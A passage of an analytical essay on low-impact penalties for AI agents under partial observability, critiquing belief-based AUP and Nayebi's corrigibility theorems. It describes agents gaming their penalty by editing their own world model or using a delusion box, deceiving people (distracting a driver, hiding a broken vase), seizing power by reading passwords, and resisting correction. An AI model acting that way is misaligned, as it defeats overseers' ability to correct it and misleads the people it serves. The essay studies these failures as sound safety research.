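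Naiff and Goel expect impact to be easier to learn than human values in general. An agent that stays within the low-impact region needs an accurate measure only there, and overestimating impact reduces performance somewhat but does no damage. They also expect people to agree more about impact than about value, and write that Gandhi and Hitler would agree that invading Poland was impactful. Where people disagree, the agent could use the highest estimate. They offer no data on how much people agree about smaller changes, and using the highest estimate could block much ordinary work.

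They ask how an agent would behave if the measure it learned differed from the true one, and whether it could get around the measure. They also ask whether an agent with fewer options, such as a language model, could do so. Their research plan has four steps:

- restate the existing measures for a POMDP with an imperfect world model, and analyse what happens to them when the model changes
- find out whether agents can learn the measures from human data, although people are biased and disagree
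- study whether a sufficiently capable agent would break the measures, and which restrictions on the agent would prevent this
- build toy environments with partial observations and imperfect models, and test the measures in them

### Later work

Nobody appears to have carried out this whole plan by December 2026. A published version of AUP that uses beliefs covers part of the first step. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* still assumes an observed state. It replaces AUP's Q-values with scores from a group of overseers, such as smaller language models, and penalizes an action by how much its scores differ from those of a cautious default. After each step, the method adds $\eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$ to the penalty weight, where $\ell_t$ is the observed harm, $\alpha$ is the harm rate the user accepts and $\eta$ is a step size. This keeps the long-run rate of harm at or below $\alpha$,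 but only for observed harm. If an agent keeps breaking vases that nobody can see, $\ell_t$ is 0 at every step and the penalty weight falls.

In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), the agent imagines the effects of an action and of doing nothing, but it also compares the values of states. Research on language-model agents has mostly looked for side effects during evaluation, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026).

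Some of the tools that Naiff and Goel's plan needs now exist. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes how to learn the transition and observation functions from partially observed runs, which would help with the toy environments. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav prove that any agent pursuing a rich enough class of goals optimally must contain a model that predicts its observations. This suggests that very capable agents would already have something like $\tilde{T}$, although the proof assumes optimal behaviour and an environment that restarts.

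### When the world model improves

A penalty that works with one world model may stop working when the agent learns a better one. Suppose a robot's model distinguishes only intact from broken vases. Setting a vase down never breaks it, so the penalty is 0. The robot then learns to recognise hairline cracks and finds that setting a vase down causes one 30% of the time. The probability of an intact vase now falls by 0.3 if "intact" means free of cracks, but the penalty is still 0 if it means that the vase holds together. Both definitions fit everything the robot learned before, and a museum and a household might choose different ones.

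The penalty can also change when all its variables keep their meaning. Suppose the agent that made breakfast learns to predict the capricious voter perfectly. It now assigns a probability of 1 to Alice winning if it serves apricots and 0 if it serves biscuits. The measured impact of the same breakfast has risen from zero to the maximum because the agent understands the world better.

Naiff and Goel want the measure to keep matching human judgements of impact through such changes. *Low impact*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, similarly requires one metric to work whether the agent represents the world in terms of atoms, blocks of space or chess moves. The entry proposes a distance between outcomes in every model the agent might use, but these distances may not agree. The blog post *technical model refinement formalism* offers a way to analyse the problem by describing each model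 as a set of features, a set of environments and a probability distribution.

Naiff and Goel also suggest a practical solution: training a separate impact classifier after the agent has learned its world model. This training would leave the world model unchanged, so it could not change the meaning of the concepts the classifier uses. This helps only until the agent starts learning about the world again.

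### An agent that edits its own model

Because the agent computes the penalty from its own model, it may gain by changing the model. In the spam example, shutting down the server scores −2.8. If the agent first edits its model to predict that the server will keep running, the computed penalty is 0 and the score is 1. Naiff and Goel compare this to reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that determines its reward, but they think the incentive here is even stronger. A lower penalty raises the agent's score and also leaves it free to do more to pursue its goal.

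Whether the agent would do this depends on which model it uses to judge the plan. The model it has before the edit predicts that the server will go down, so an agent that judges the whole plan with that model scores it at −2.8 and rejects it. An agent that maximizes the score it will compute later scores the plan at 1 and accepts it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes a related 2016 result by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter, who showed that self-modification is harmless if the agent evaluates futures with its current utility function. An impact measure would similarly need the agent to evaluate futures with its current world model.

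Armstrong and Levinstein had already considered this argument but did not find it fully reassuring. A designer might carelessly define the probabilities as the output of a particular computer. The agent could then satisfy the definition by modifying the computer. It could also change the data that goes into the computer. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) discusses a simple version of this, Ring and Orseau's delusion box, which lets an agent replace its observations with any it chooses. A reward-seeking agent that becomes sure the box exists will use it, because it can then give itself the maximum reward at every step. Observational wireheading exploits the same weakness in AUP.

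A designer could prevent the agent from editing its model by freezing the part that computes the penalty. But if the frozen model doesn't include the mail archive, the agent can never learn to count deleting the archive as a side effect.

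## How could reachability and attainable utility be computed from beliefs?

An agent's belief assigns a probability to every possible state, so the agent can compute a penalty without knowing the true state. But the belief can enter the formulas at several points, and the penalty depends on which one is used. For example, the same turn of a valve can get a penalty of 1 in one version and 0 in another.

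In a 2018 reply to Krakovna's comment on his post, Turner argued that outside a gridworld, relative reachability would need a way to turn a history of observations into a probability distribution over physical worlds, and a model of what the agent can reach from each world. It would also need a second distribution for the case in which the agent does nothing, a distance that weights the differences between worlds, and a decision about which worlds matter. Turner meant this list as an argument for AUP with goals about observations, which needs only a model that predicts observations.

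The task is easier than the list suggests. In a POMDP, the belief is the first distribution, and applying the no-op to the belief gives the second. The transition function determines what the agent can reach. Designers still have to choose the distance and the important states, but they also have to do this when the agent observes the full state.

### Averaging the reachability penalty

Comparing every world in one distribution with every world in the other would be a mistake, because it would penalize the robot for doing nothing. In the hidden corridor, the robot assigns 0.1 to a vase and 0.9 to no vase. If it does nothing, the current and baseline distributions are the same. But comparing all combinations would pair an empty corridor now with a vase in the baseline. That pair has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and a loss of 0.5, so the robot would get a penalty of 0.045.

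The comparison has to start from the same state on both sides. Let $s_a$ be the state that follows $s$ after action $a$, and $s_\varnothing$ the state that follows it after the no-op. If actions have no random outcomes, the averaged penalty is

$$\sum_s b(s)\, d_{RR}(s_a;\, s_\varnothing)$$

Nobody appears to have published this as an impact measure, but it follows from the definitions. Standing still now has a penalty of 0. Swinging the arm has a penalty of 0.5 if there is a vase and 0 if there isn't, so its average penalty is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.05.

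This version also removes the robot's reason not to look, which came from basing the penalty on later discoveries. Suppose the swing is worth 1 unit of reward and $\beta = 10$. Swinging in the dark then scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the robot first lights a lamp, which lowers its reward by 0.2, it will find the corridor empty nine times in ten and swing. Otherwise it will see the vase and not swing, because swinging would score 1 − 5 = −4. Looking first therefore scores 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 on average, so the robot lights the lamp.

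If using the lamp subtracted 0.5 from the robot's score, looking would score only 0.4, and the robot would swing in the dark. Over a hundred such corridors, it would break about ten vases. That is the right decision if $\beta$ reflects what a vase is worth and the belief is accurate. A robot that wrongly put the chance of a vase at 0.01 would compute a penalty of 0.005 for the same swing.

### Two ways to average AUP

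AUP has the same Q-value difference inside an absolute value, so the designer can average either before or after taking it. For one auxiliary goal, the average of changes is

$$\sum_s b(s)\,\big|Q(s,a) - Q(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

and the change in the average is

$$\Big|\sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a) - \sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,\varnothing)\Big|$$

The size of the change in the average is never larger than the average size of the changes, by the triangle inequality. If $x(s)$ is the change in state $s$, then $|\sum_s b(s)x(s)| \le \sum_s b(s)|x(s)|$, because gains and losses can cancel on the left but not on the right. The two sides are equal if the change has the same sign in every possible state, as with the vase, which the swing can only destroy.

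The difference can be as large as the scale allows. Suppose a robot passes a valve that is equally likely to be open or closed, and the robot can't see which. It has one step in which it can turn the valve, and doing so would flip the valve's position and jam it there. The auxiliary goal is worth 1 if the valve ends up open.

| True position | Value if the robot waits | Value if it turns the valve | Change |
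|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Closed | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The average of changes is 1, because turning the valve changes this goal's value by 1 in either state, but the change in the average is 0, because the average stays at 0.5. Adding the goal "valve closed" doesn't help, since its average also stays at 0.5. A goal such as "someone can still turn the valve" would work, because its value falls from 1 to 0 in both states, but the designer would have to think of it.

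The published proposals use the change in the average. Turner's 2018 post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, compares expected attainable utilities, and Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, takes the difference between two belief averages. If the robot turns a valve that it believes is open with probability 0.5, the probability is still 0.5 afterwards, so the average does not change. But whoever runs the plant probably set the valve on purpose and wants it left where it is, in which case the measure misses a change that is almost certainly bad. One can still defend the measure here, because the valve is as good after the turn as before to somebody who knows no more than the robot.

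The average of changes has the opposite weakness, because it brings back butterfly effects. Suppose a storm will occur next year in 20% of the detailed atmospheric states the robot considers possible. If the robot lifts its arm, a storm will still occur in 20% of them, but an unrelated 20%. The outcome differs in 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the states, so a goal about the storm adds 0.32 to the average of changes but 0 to the change in the average.

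The average of changes also depends on whether a random event happens before or after the robot acts. Suppose an electronic valve's position will be set at random in the next step, and pressing a button reverses the result. In a fully observed environment, ordinary AUP averages over that chance when it computes each Q-value, so the Q-value is 0.5 with or without the button press and the penalty is 0. If the position was set a moment earlier and the robot can't see it, the average of changes is 1, even though the robot has the same information and options. The fixed random seed that Krakovna and colleagues suggested has the same effect, because it moves future chance into the hidden state. Neither average is therefore better in general. To use the average of changes, a designer has to keep chaotic details out of the state, while using the change in the average requires finding goals for which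 the effects do not cancel.

### The penalty on learning

Both averages still use the Q-values of states, which assume that the agent will see the true state when it chooses its next action. That overestimates what a robot with poor sensors can do. The standard correction is to compute the Q-values for beliefs instead. The reward for an action is then its average over the belief, as in *Learning What Information to Give in Partially Observed Domains* (2018), and the Q-value is

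$$Q_i(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,R_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o \Pr(o \mid a,b)\, \max_{a'} Q_i(b_{a,o},\, a')$$

where $b_{a,o}$ is the belief after action $a$ and observation $o$. The AUP penalty keeps its form, with $b$ in place of $s$.

This gives the correct value for what the agent can achieve, but it also penalizes learning. For example, a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the robot may open only one. A lamp shows which box holds the prize, but it is about to go out. If the robot waits, it will have to guess, so the goal of getting the prize is worth 0.5. If it looks now, the goal is worth 1. Ignoring discounting, the penalty for looking is 0.5, although looking changes only the robot's knowledge.

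The robot can't predict which way the look will shift its belief. Half the time it becomes certain of the left box and half the time of the right, so each box still has an average probability of 0.5. The gain comes from the maximum in the formula, because the robot has to make one choice for both cases before the look but can make the right choice in each case afterwards.

The penalty is much smaller if the lamp stays on, because a robot that waits can look one step later. With $\gamma = 0.9$, looking immediately and then opening the right box is worth 0.9, and waiting one step first is worth 0.81, a difference of 0.09. The problem is therefore worst for information the agent can get only now.

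Some penalty on learning may be desirable. An agent that reads an administrator's password changes no files but can then do far more, and a designer who fears that an agent will seize power would want a large penalty for that. But a penalty on gains can also discourage precautions. In the dark corridor, suppose there are two goals, one worth 1 if a vase is intact at the end and one worth 1 if the robot correctly reports whether there was a vase at the start. Swinging the arm lowers the value of the first goal from 0.1 to 0. If the lamp works only now, looking raises the value of the second from 0.9 to 1, because the robot no longer has to guess. Both actions get a penalty of 0.1, so the robot is discouraged from checking for a vase as much as from risking breaking one.

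Penalizing only losses would solve this, because observing never makes an agent that plans optimally do worse on average. However, it would also stop penalizing the agent for disabling its off switch or acquiring other kinds of power.

Averaging state Q-values doesn't penalize looking, but it can also fail to penalize destroying information. Suppose the two boxes are closed and opaque, and the only record of which one holds the prize is a file that the robot hasn't read. If the robot deletes the file, its chance of getting the prize drops from 1 to 0.5. State Q-values are 1 before and after the deletion, because they are computed as if the robot will know where the prize is. The table compares the three methods on these examples, without discounting and with one goal each.

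| Action and goal | Average of changes | Change in the average | Q-values of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging in the dark, "vase intact" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Turning the hidden valve, "valve open" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lifting an arm, "storm next year" | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Looking at the boxes, "get the prize" | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Deleting the record, "get the prize" | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The last two rows are the hardest to reconcile because none of these three methods penalizes deleting the record without also penalizing the look. A designer can distinguish the two actions by counting only losses or by adding a goal about the record.

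### Can an agent get back to a belief?

Relative reachability has the same problem, but more severely, if beliefs replace states throughout. The agent would then have to regain an exact belief, which is usually impossible because it can't unlearn what it has seen.

If the corridor robot has a lamp that lights up for one step and leaves no trace, it has six possible beliefs, because it can be at the left or right end and its probability of a vase can be 0.1, 0 or 1. From the start, it can certainly reach the four beliefs with probability 0.1 or 0, since a swing guarantees that there is no vase. It has a 0.1 chance of reaching each of the two beliefs with probability 1. After a swing, it can reach only the two beliefs with probability 0, so the average loss is (1 + 1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/6, or about 0.367. If the robot looks instead, it has a 0.9 chance of seeing no vase, which makes the same four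 beliefs unreachable. It has a 0.1 chance of seeing a vase, in which case it loses only the two beliefs with probability 0.1. The average loss from looking is about 0.363, almost the same as from the swing.

Imperfect sensors don't solve this problem. The vase sensor described at the beginning multiplies the odds of a vase by 4.5 with each positive signal and divides them by 8 with each negative one, so no combination of signals brings the odds back to exactly where they were. A belief can return if the world changes, for instance if people keep moving vases in and out until old observations are worthless, but that doesn't depend on whether the robot did any damage.

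A better approach is to keep beliefs as the starting point and make the target a set of states $G$:

$$R(b;\,G) = \max_{\pi}\, \Pr(\text{the agent reaches } G \mid b, \pi)$$

where the policy $\pi$ can use only the agent's history. Researchers on planning already study problems of this kind. *Quantum POMDPs* (2014) describes goal POMDPs, in which the solution is the policy most likely to reach a goal state from the initial belief. Using the formula in an impact measure appears to be new, but it corrects an error in the original definition. In the example of the key and the two drawers, the reachability of holding the key is now 0.5 instead of 1.

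In the corridor, let each of the four states be a target. If the robot waits, it has a 0.1 chance of being able to reach each of the two states with a vase, and it can certainly reach the two without. If it swings, the chance for each state with a vase is 0. The penalty is (0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.05, the same as the average over states.

The robot has to compute this before it looks. At that point, looking leaves the chance of reaching a state with a vase at 0.1. If the program instead used the belief after the look, then nine times in ten the robot would find the corridor empty, the chance would fall to 0, and the look would get a penalty of 0.05.

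Using the probability that the agent can reach a target works better than counting the target as reachable whenever that probability meets a fixed threshold, because a threshold makes reachability jump between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the states with a vase never count as reachable, so the swing has a penalty of 0. With a threshold of 0.05, they count fully until the swing, and the penalty is 0.5, as if the vase were certainly there. An agent could also reduce the chance of reaching a target from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing whether it counts as reachable under a threshold of 0.5.

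Even then, the agent may reach a target without noticing. In the goal POMDPs of *Quantum POMDPs*, the agent knows when it has reached the goal, but the robot in the dark corridor may be in (left, vase) and never find out. Not knowing this makes no difference to a penalty for breaking vases, but it would matter for a future task such as delivering the vase to its owner, which requires the robot to find it.

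### Whose beliefs?

All these penalties use the agent's beliefs. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out in a comment on Turner's *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019) that someone who maximizes an expected utility $\mathbb{E}[u(X)]$ has preferences about $X$, a set of variables in that person's own model of the world. Those variables may not correspond to anything real. For example, some people believe in ghosts and care whether the ghosts are happy.

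An AI that preserves people's attainable $\mathbb{E}[u(X)]$ would count itself successful if they could still do things that made them believe the ghosts were happy. Wentworth concluded that this leads directly to deceit. Preserving the attainable $u(X)$ itself would avoid the deceit, but if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would preserve their happiness.

Turner agreed and added an example. A person is about to drive off a cliff, and the AI predicts that if they keep thinking, they will notice the danger and lower their estimate of what they can attain, so it distracts them. He conceded that the formal definitions were not good enough to serve as an explicit objective. AUP tries to avoid this problem by penalizing an agent for actions that catastrophically disempower people, so that in practice the agent would not obstruct them, even though it doesn't aim to leave them free.

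The reply makes sense for takeovers, but it doesn't cover a small deception about a small accident. Suppose a robot breaks a vase that its owner keeps in a closed box, then puts the box back on the shelf. The owner still believes the vase is intact, so a penalty computed from the owner's expected utility is 0. The robot's own probability that the vase is intact has fallen from 1 to 0, so a penalty computed from the robot's belief and a goal about the vase is positive.

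In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth makes the wider argument that people's preferences are about the world, but their judgements depend on what they see of it. For example, an AI might show someone pictures of two possible worlds, one of which contains a genocide in a distant country that the pictures don't make obvious. The person would rank the two about equally, although they would much prefer the one without the genocide. Asking people to judge an action's effects therefore doesn't remove the need for accurate beliefs about what the action did.

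### The cost of planning with beliefs

Computing Q-values for beliefs means solving a POMDP for each auxiliary goal. *A Model Approximation Scheme for Planning in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* says this is difficult partly because the effects of an action may take several steps to show. By then they are mixed up with the effects of later actions, so the agent has to consider each action together with many possible continuations.

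With five actions and two possible observations, each step has ten possible action-observation pairs, so ten steps allow ten billion histories. In general, finding an optimal policy is PSPACE-complete even when the number of steps is fixed in advance, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Low-Resource Communities* (2019). AUP with 30 auxiliary goals would require solving 30 such problems in addition to the task. Relative reachability on the board with 9,900 states would require solving one for each target state, unless the designer grouped the states into larger sets.

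The averages of state penalties take far less computation, because the agent can solve ordinary MDPs in advance, look up the Q-values and weight them by its belief. It still needs the belief, and the saving depends on calculating as if it will soon observe the full state.

### When only the goal is hidden

Turner and colleagues' 2022 paper on side effect regularization does solve a POMDP efficiently, because only the goal is hidden from the agent. The agent, called the assistant, is given a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over reward functions. The human reveals the true reward function at a random time $t$, and the assistant can learn nothing about it before then. Turner and colleagues call this a delayed specification assistance game and compare it to an empty restaurant that should be ready for whatever the next customer orders.

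Once the assistant knows the true function, it should simply maximize it. The main theorem gives the value of what the assistant does before then:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{t} \gamma^i\, \mathbb{E}\big[\bar{R}(s_i)\big]\Big] + \mathbb{E}_t\big[\gamma^{t+1}\, \text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s_t,\gamma)\big]$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the average of the possible reward functions. POWER is the average reward the assistant could obtain from its current state by pursuing each of those functions optimally, with the current step excluded and the total rescaled. The assistant should therefore collect the reward it expects now while staying able to pursue whichever goal the human reveals. This gives a reason for AUP's general approach, though Turner and colleagues do not derive AUP itself as a solution.

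If the human reveals the goal with a fixed probability $p$ at each step, the assistant can find the best policy by solving an ordinary MDP. It can also treat the loss of future ability as a penalty with weight $p/(1-p)$, which is 1 for $p = 0.5$ and about 0.11 for $p = 0.1$. This weight shrinks to 0 as $p$ approaches 0, although the paper states that it grows without limit. The shrinking weight is consistent with the paper's other remark that an assistant whose goal will never be corrected can do no better than maximize the average reward.

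Turner and colleagues tested the criterion in two of the AUP gridworlds, one with a crate and one with a pacing person. They let an AUP agent and an agent without a penalty act for ten steps, then calculated how well each could pursue 1,000 random reward functions that neither had seen. The AUP agent scored higher on 78% of the functions in the crate gridworld but only 49% in the other, where the median difference slightly favored the agent without a penalty. Turner and colleagues could not explain why the results differed between the two gridworlds.

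With a reward function that penalized the specific side effect, the AUP agent was ahead by 472 and 495 points. With the sign of that function reversed, the agent was behind by only 2 and 20. The large lead is unsurprising, as the paper acknowledges, because its designers built AUP to pass these tests. The small losses are better evidence that the agent kept its options open. The 49% figure suggests that keeping them open made little difference to most random goals in the second gridworld.

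The theorem assumes that the state is fully observed, so none of this helps a robot that cannot see the vase. Under that assumption, the assistant needs a belief only about the goal, and that belief stays the same until the human speaks. If the state were hidden too, the assistant would need a belief over combinations of states and goals, and the reduction to an ordinary MDP would no longer apply.

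The paper does not attempt that extension, which would at least treat learning differently from AUP. AUP penalizes changes in what the agent can achieve, whereas this game rewards being able to achieve more, so looking into the boxes would raise the assistant's score. But reading the administrator's password would raise it too. Turner and colleagues warn that an assistant that maximizes its own power might prevent people from correcting it.

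## What does the published belief-based penalty guarantee?

Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, defines a version of AUP for an assistant that does not see the state, and proves theorems about the corrigibility of an assistant that uses it. A corrigible AI system lets people correct it or switch it off. The impact penalty is one of five objectives that are together meant to ensure corrigibility. According to the main theorem, an ideal assistant always has a penalty of exactly zero. This claim is false for many useful tasks, and a penalty of zero doesn't rule out irreversible damage.

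### The off-switch game

An assistant and a human play a single round. The game begins in a random state $S$ that neither sees, and each gets a separate observation. The assistant can send the human a message. It then either carries out an action $a$ without permission (bypassing the off switch), asks for permission and waits, or switches itself off. If it asks, it carries out $a$ when the human replies ON and shuts down when the human replies OFF. The result is worth $u_a(S)$ if the action goes ahead and $u_o(S)$ if it doesn't, and both values lie between $-B$ and $B$.

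In the hidden corridor, for example, $a$ is swinging the arm, the robot assigns probability 0.1 to a vase being there, and the human may or may not be able to see the vase.

Garber and colleagues introduced the partially observable form of the game in 2025. They found that an assistant can have less reason to wait when the human knows more, because asking for permission conveys information. Nayebi avoids this effect by rewarding the assistant for waiting, regardless of what either player knows.

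### The penalty

The designer chooses $k$ auxiliary functions $u^{(i)}$, each of which gives every state a score between 0 and 1. The penalty is

$$\text{BeliefAUP} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big|\mathbb{E}_{S\sim b}\big[u^{(i)}(S)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S\sim b'}\big[u^{(i)}(S)\big]\Big|$$

Here $b$ is the assistant's belief after its observation, and $b'$ is its predicted belief about the next state, given its own move and the human's reply. Suppose the only auxiliary is "there is an intact vase" and the human approves every request. The expected score is 0.1 before the swing and 0 after it, so the penalty is 0.1.

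### Five weighted objectives

The assistant maximizes the weighted sum $U_A = \alpha_1U_1 + \dots + \alpha_5U_5$, where $\alpha_1$ is the largest weight. The weights in the table are only examples.

| Objective | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for asking permission, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | 20 |
| Access to the off switch | minus the change in the expected value of "the off switch works" | 10 |
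| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 8 |
| Low impact | minus BeliefAUP | 4 |
| Task | $u_a$ or $u_o$ | 1 |

Nayebi keeps the objectives separate because of another result in the paper, that no single stream of reward can make an agent corrigible in every POMDP of a certain kind. The five objectives still add up to one number, but gaps between the weights are supposed to make the sum behave like a strict order of priority:

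$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5$$

With $B = 1$ and $c_{\min} = -1$, the weights in the table meet all three conditions, since 20 > 11, 8 > 3 and 4 > 2. By Theorem 1, every optimal assistant then asks for permission, leaves the off switch as usable as before, sends only true messages, has an impact penalty of 0, and does its task as well as possible within those limits.

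$c_{\min}$ describes the assistant's smallest possible nonzero penalty. Setting it to −1 treats the penalty as always 0 or 1, but beliefs allow much smaller nonzero values. The penalty for the swing in the dark corridor is 0.1, so $\alpha_4$ would have to be more than 20 times $\alpha_5$. With the weights in the table, the robot loses only 0.4 for the swing, while the task can be worth up to 2 more if it goes ahead. If the swing affects only one of 30 auxiliaries, the penalty is 0.1/30, and $\alpha_4$ has to be more than 600 times $\alpha_5$.

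Nayebi's revised version, which appeared in workshop proceedings in February 2026, offers two remedies. The designer can round every penalty up to a multiple of some fixed step. With a step of 0.1, a weight ratio just above 20 is enough, but a penalty of 0.0001 then counts as 0.1. The designer can instead ignore penalties up to a tolerance and count only the excess. This helps if the possible penalties are either tiny or large. Otherwise, a penalty just above the tolerance leaves an excess close to 0, and the required weight is as large as before.

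### How much error does the guarantee allow?

Theorem 2 covers an assistant that has learned its objectives imperfectly or plans imperfectly. The assistant fails if it acts without permission, switches itself off, lies or has any impact penalty above 0. The theorem bounds the probability of failure:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le C\varepsilon, \qquad C = \frac{1}{\Delta_1}+\frac{1}{\Delta_2}+\frac{1}{\Delta_3}, \qquad \varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$$

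The planning error $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ is the amount by which the assistant's expected utility falls short of the best possible. The modelling error $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest difference, over all histories, between the learned total utility and the true one. The margins $\Delta_j$ measure how comfortably the weights meet the three conditions:

$$\Delta_1 = 2\alpha_1 - 2\alpha_3 - \alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5 = 40 - 16 - 4 - 2 = 18$$
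$$\Delta_2 = 2\alpha_3 - \alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5 = 16 - 4 - 2 = 10$$
$$\Delta_3 = |c_{\min}|\,\alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5 = 4 - 2 = 2$$

$C$ is therefore 1/18 + 1/10 + 1/2, or about 0.66. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the probability of failure is at most about 0.066. Most of this bound comes from the impact penalty, which has the smallest margin.

An $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 is a very small error. With these weights, $U_A$ can lie anywhere between −43 and 29, and even an assistant that plans perfectly must estimate it to within 0.025 to keep $\varepsilon$ at 0.1. If the assistant's estimate of its impact is wrong by 0.1 in a single possible history, $U_A$ is wrong by 0.4 and $\varepsilon$ is at least 1.6, which puts the bound above 1, where it guarantees nothing.

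In the abstract, Nayebi describes the result in terms of mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a small error in every history. A small mean-squared error can be very different from a small error in every history when part of the world is hidden. If the assistant badly misjudges one history in a million, its mean-squared error hardly changes, but that history alone determines $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$.

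The proof also assumes more than it needs to. Nayebi measures the planning error on the true utility, so an assistant with a small planning error must already do well on the true utility, whatever the learned utility is. In practice, a developer can only check how well the assistant does on the learned utility. If the assistant is within $\varepsilon'$ of the best possible learned utility, it is within $\varepsilon' + 2\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ of the best possible true utility. This would replace the factor 4 with 2, but an error of 0.1 in the impact estimate would still give a bound of about 0.52.

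### Several rounds

In the longer game, the assistant plays $T$ rounds, chooses among several actions and can create sub-agents that inherit its objectives. A discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rounds count for less. Theorem 3 bounds the probability of at least one failure:

$$\Pr(\text{failure in any round}) \le \Big(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + \frac{4\varepsilon_{\text{model}}}{1-\gamma}\Big)\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{3}\frac{1}{\Delta_j-\varepsilon_0}\Big)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{-t}$$

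The new term is

$$\varepsilon_0 = \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5)$$

$\varepsilon_0$ is the most that one choice could change the total reward of all later rounds. Every margin has to be larger than $\varepsilon_0$, because otherwise the assistant might gain enough later to make up for misbehaving now.

That condition is very hard to meet. The example weights add up to 43 and the smallest margin is 2, so $\gamma$ has to be below 1/44, or about 0.023, whereas the AUP gridworld experiments used 0.996. Changing the weights helps only a little. Three of the weights are larger than $\alpha_4$, so $\varepsilon_0$ is more than $8\gamma\alpha_4/(1-\gamma)$. The third margin is less than $\alpha_4$, so it can exceed $\varepsilon_0$ only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9, whatever the weights are.

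Nayebi's appendix gives a limit of 1/3 on the discount factor $\gamma$ when $c_{\min} = -1$, but that calculation leaves out the larger weights. For higher discount factors, the appendix suggests clipping the rewards to a maximum size. Clipping every round's reward to the same range would not work for $\gamma \ge 1/2$, because it limits the benefit of behaving well now as much as the possible gain later.

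The failure probability is proportional to the error, as Nayebi emphasises for the single round, but for a fixed $\gamma$ the bound also increases exponentially with the number of rounds, $T$. With the example weights, $\gamma = 0.01$ and three rounds, the last sum is 1 + 100 + 10,000, and the error has to be below about 0.00009 for the bound to be less than 1.

Theorem 3 has two other parts. One concerns a "control meter" that rises from 0 to 1 as people gradually lose control of the assistant. If the assistant never fails, the chance that the meter passes 0.9 within ten rounds is at most 0.96, which is a weak guarantee. The other part guarantees that the human benefits overall if the error is small enough. Nayebi's formula for the allowed error applies only if the task always goes as well as possible, and the allowed error is then 0.

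### What a penalty of zero allows

Even where the theorems hold, they guarantee only that the expected auxiliary scores stay the same. The proofs work for any auxiliaries. If every auxiliary gives the same score to all states, the penalty is 0 whatever the assistant does. Nayebi writes that sufficiently diverse auxiliaries will ensure reversibility, but no step of the proof uses their diversity. A robot whose auxiliaries don't depend on whether a vase is intact can break the vase and still satisfy the theorem.

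Opposite changes can also cancel, as they did for the hidden valve, because the formula is the change in the average.

The auxiliaries measure the current state of the world rather than what the agent could still achieve from it. This differs greatly from AUP, which compares Q-values. The penalty therefore resembles Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison of expected utilities and cannot distinguish reversible changes from irreversible ones. For a corridor with a visible vase and two auxiliaries, "vase intact" and "robot at the left end", the table compares the AUP ratios for similar goals with BeliefAUP, assuming that the human approves every action.

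| Action | AUP, visible vase | BeliefAUP, visible vase | BeliefAUP, hidden vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging the arm | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Walking to the other end | 0.045 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

AUP penalizes breaking the vase ten times as much as a walk that the robot can undo in one step. BeliefAUP treats the two actions alike when the vase is visible. When the vase is hidden, it penalizes the walk ten times as much as breaking the vase.

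The formula also doesn't count delayed effects, such as a vase breaking two steps later on a conveyor belt, because it covers only one step ahead. If an assistant reads an administrator's password, the penalty is 0 unless the designer thought to include an auxiliary about passwords.

Designers can build some attainability into the auxiliaries. The Nayebi revision proposes an auxiliary that measures whether anyone could switch the assistant off within a given number of steps while the assistant does nothing. Another checks that the assistant's objectives and their weights are unchanged. Both help against an agent that tries to seize power, but neither would detect a broken vase.

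### The human's reply is evidence

The belief $b'$ takes the human's reply into account, while $b$ does not. If the human can see something the assistant can't, the assistant learns about the world from the reply, and the formula counts this learning as impact.

Suppose the human can see the whole corridor and approves the swing only if there is no vase. One time in ten there is a vase and the human refuses. The robot's belief that there is a vase then rises from 0.1 to 1 and the penalty is 0.9, although nothing in the corridor has changed. The other nine times, the human approves, so the robot's belief falls from 0.1 to 0 and the penalty is 0.1, although the swing hits nothing.

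| Human | Average penalty | Chance of a broken vase |
|---|---|---|
| Approves only if there is no vase | 0.18 | 0 |
| Always approves | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Always refuses | 0 | 0 |

The careful human never lets a vase break but causes the highest average penalty. An assistant that could influence the replies with a true message would therefore get a lower average penalty by getting the human to approve everything than by helping the human decide well. The revised version still uses the reply only in $b'$, so it would give the same figures.

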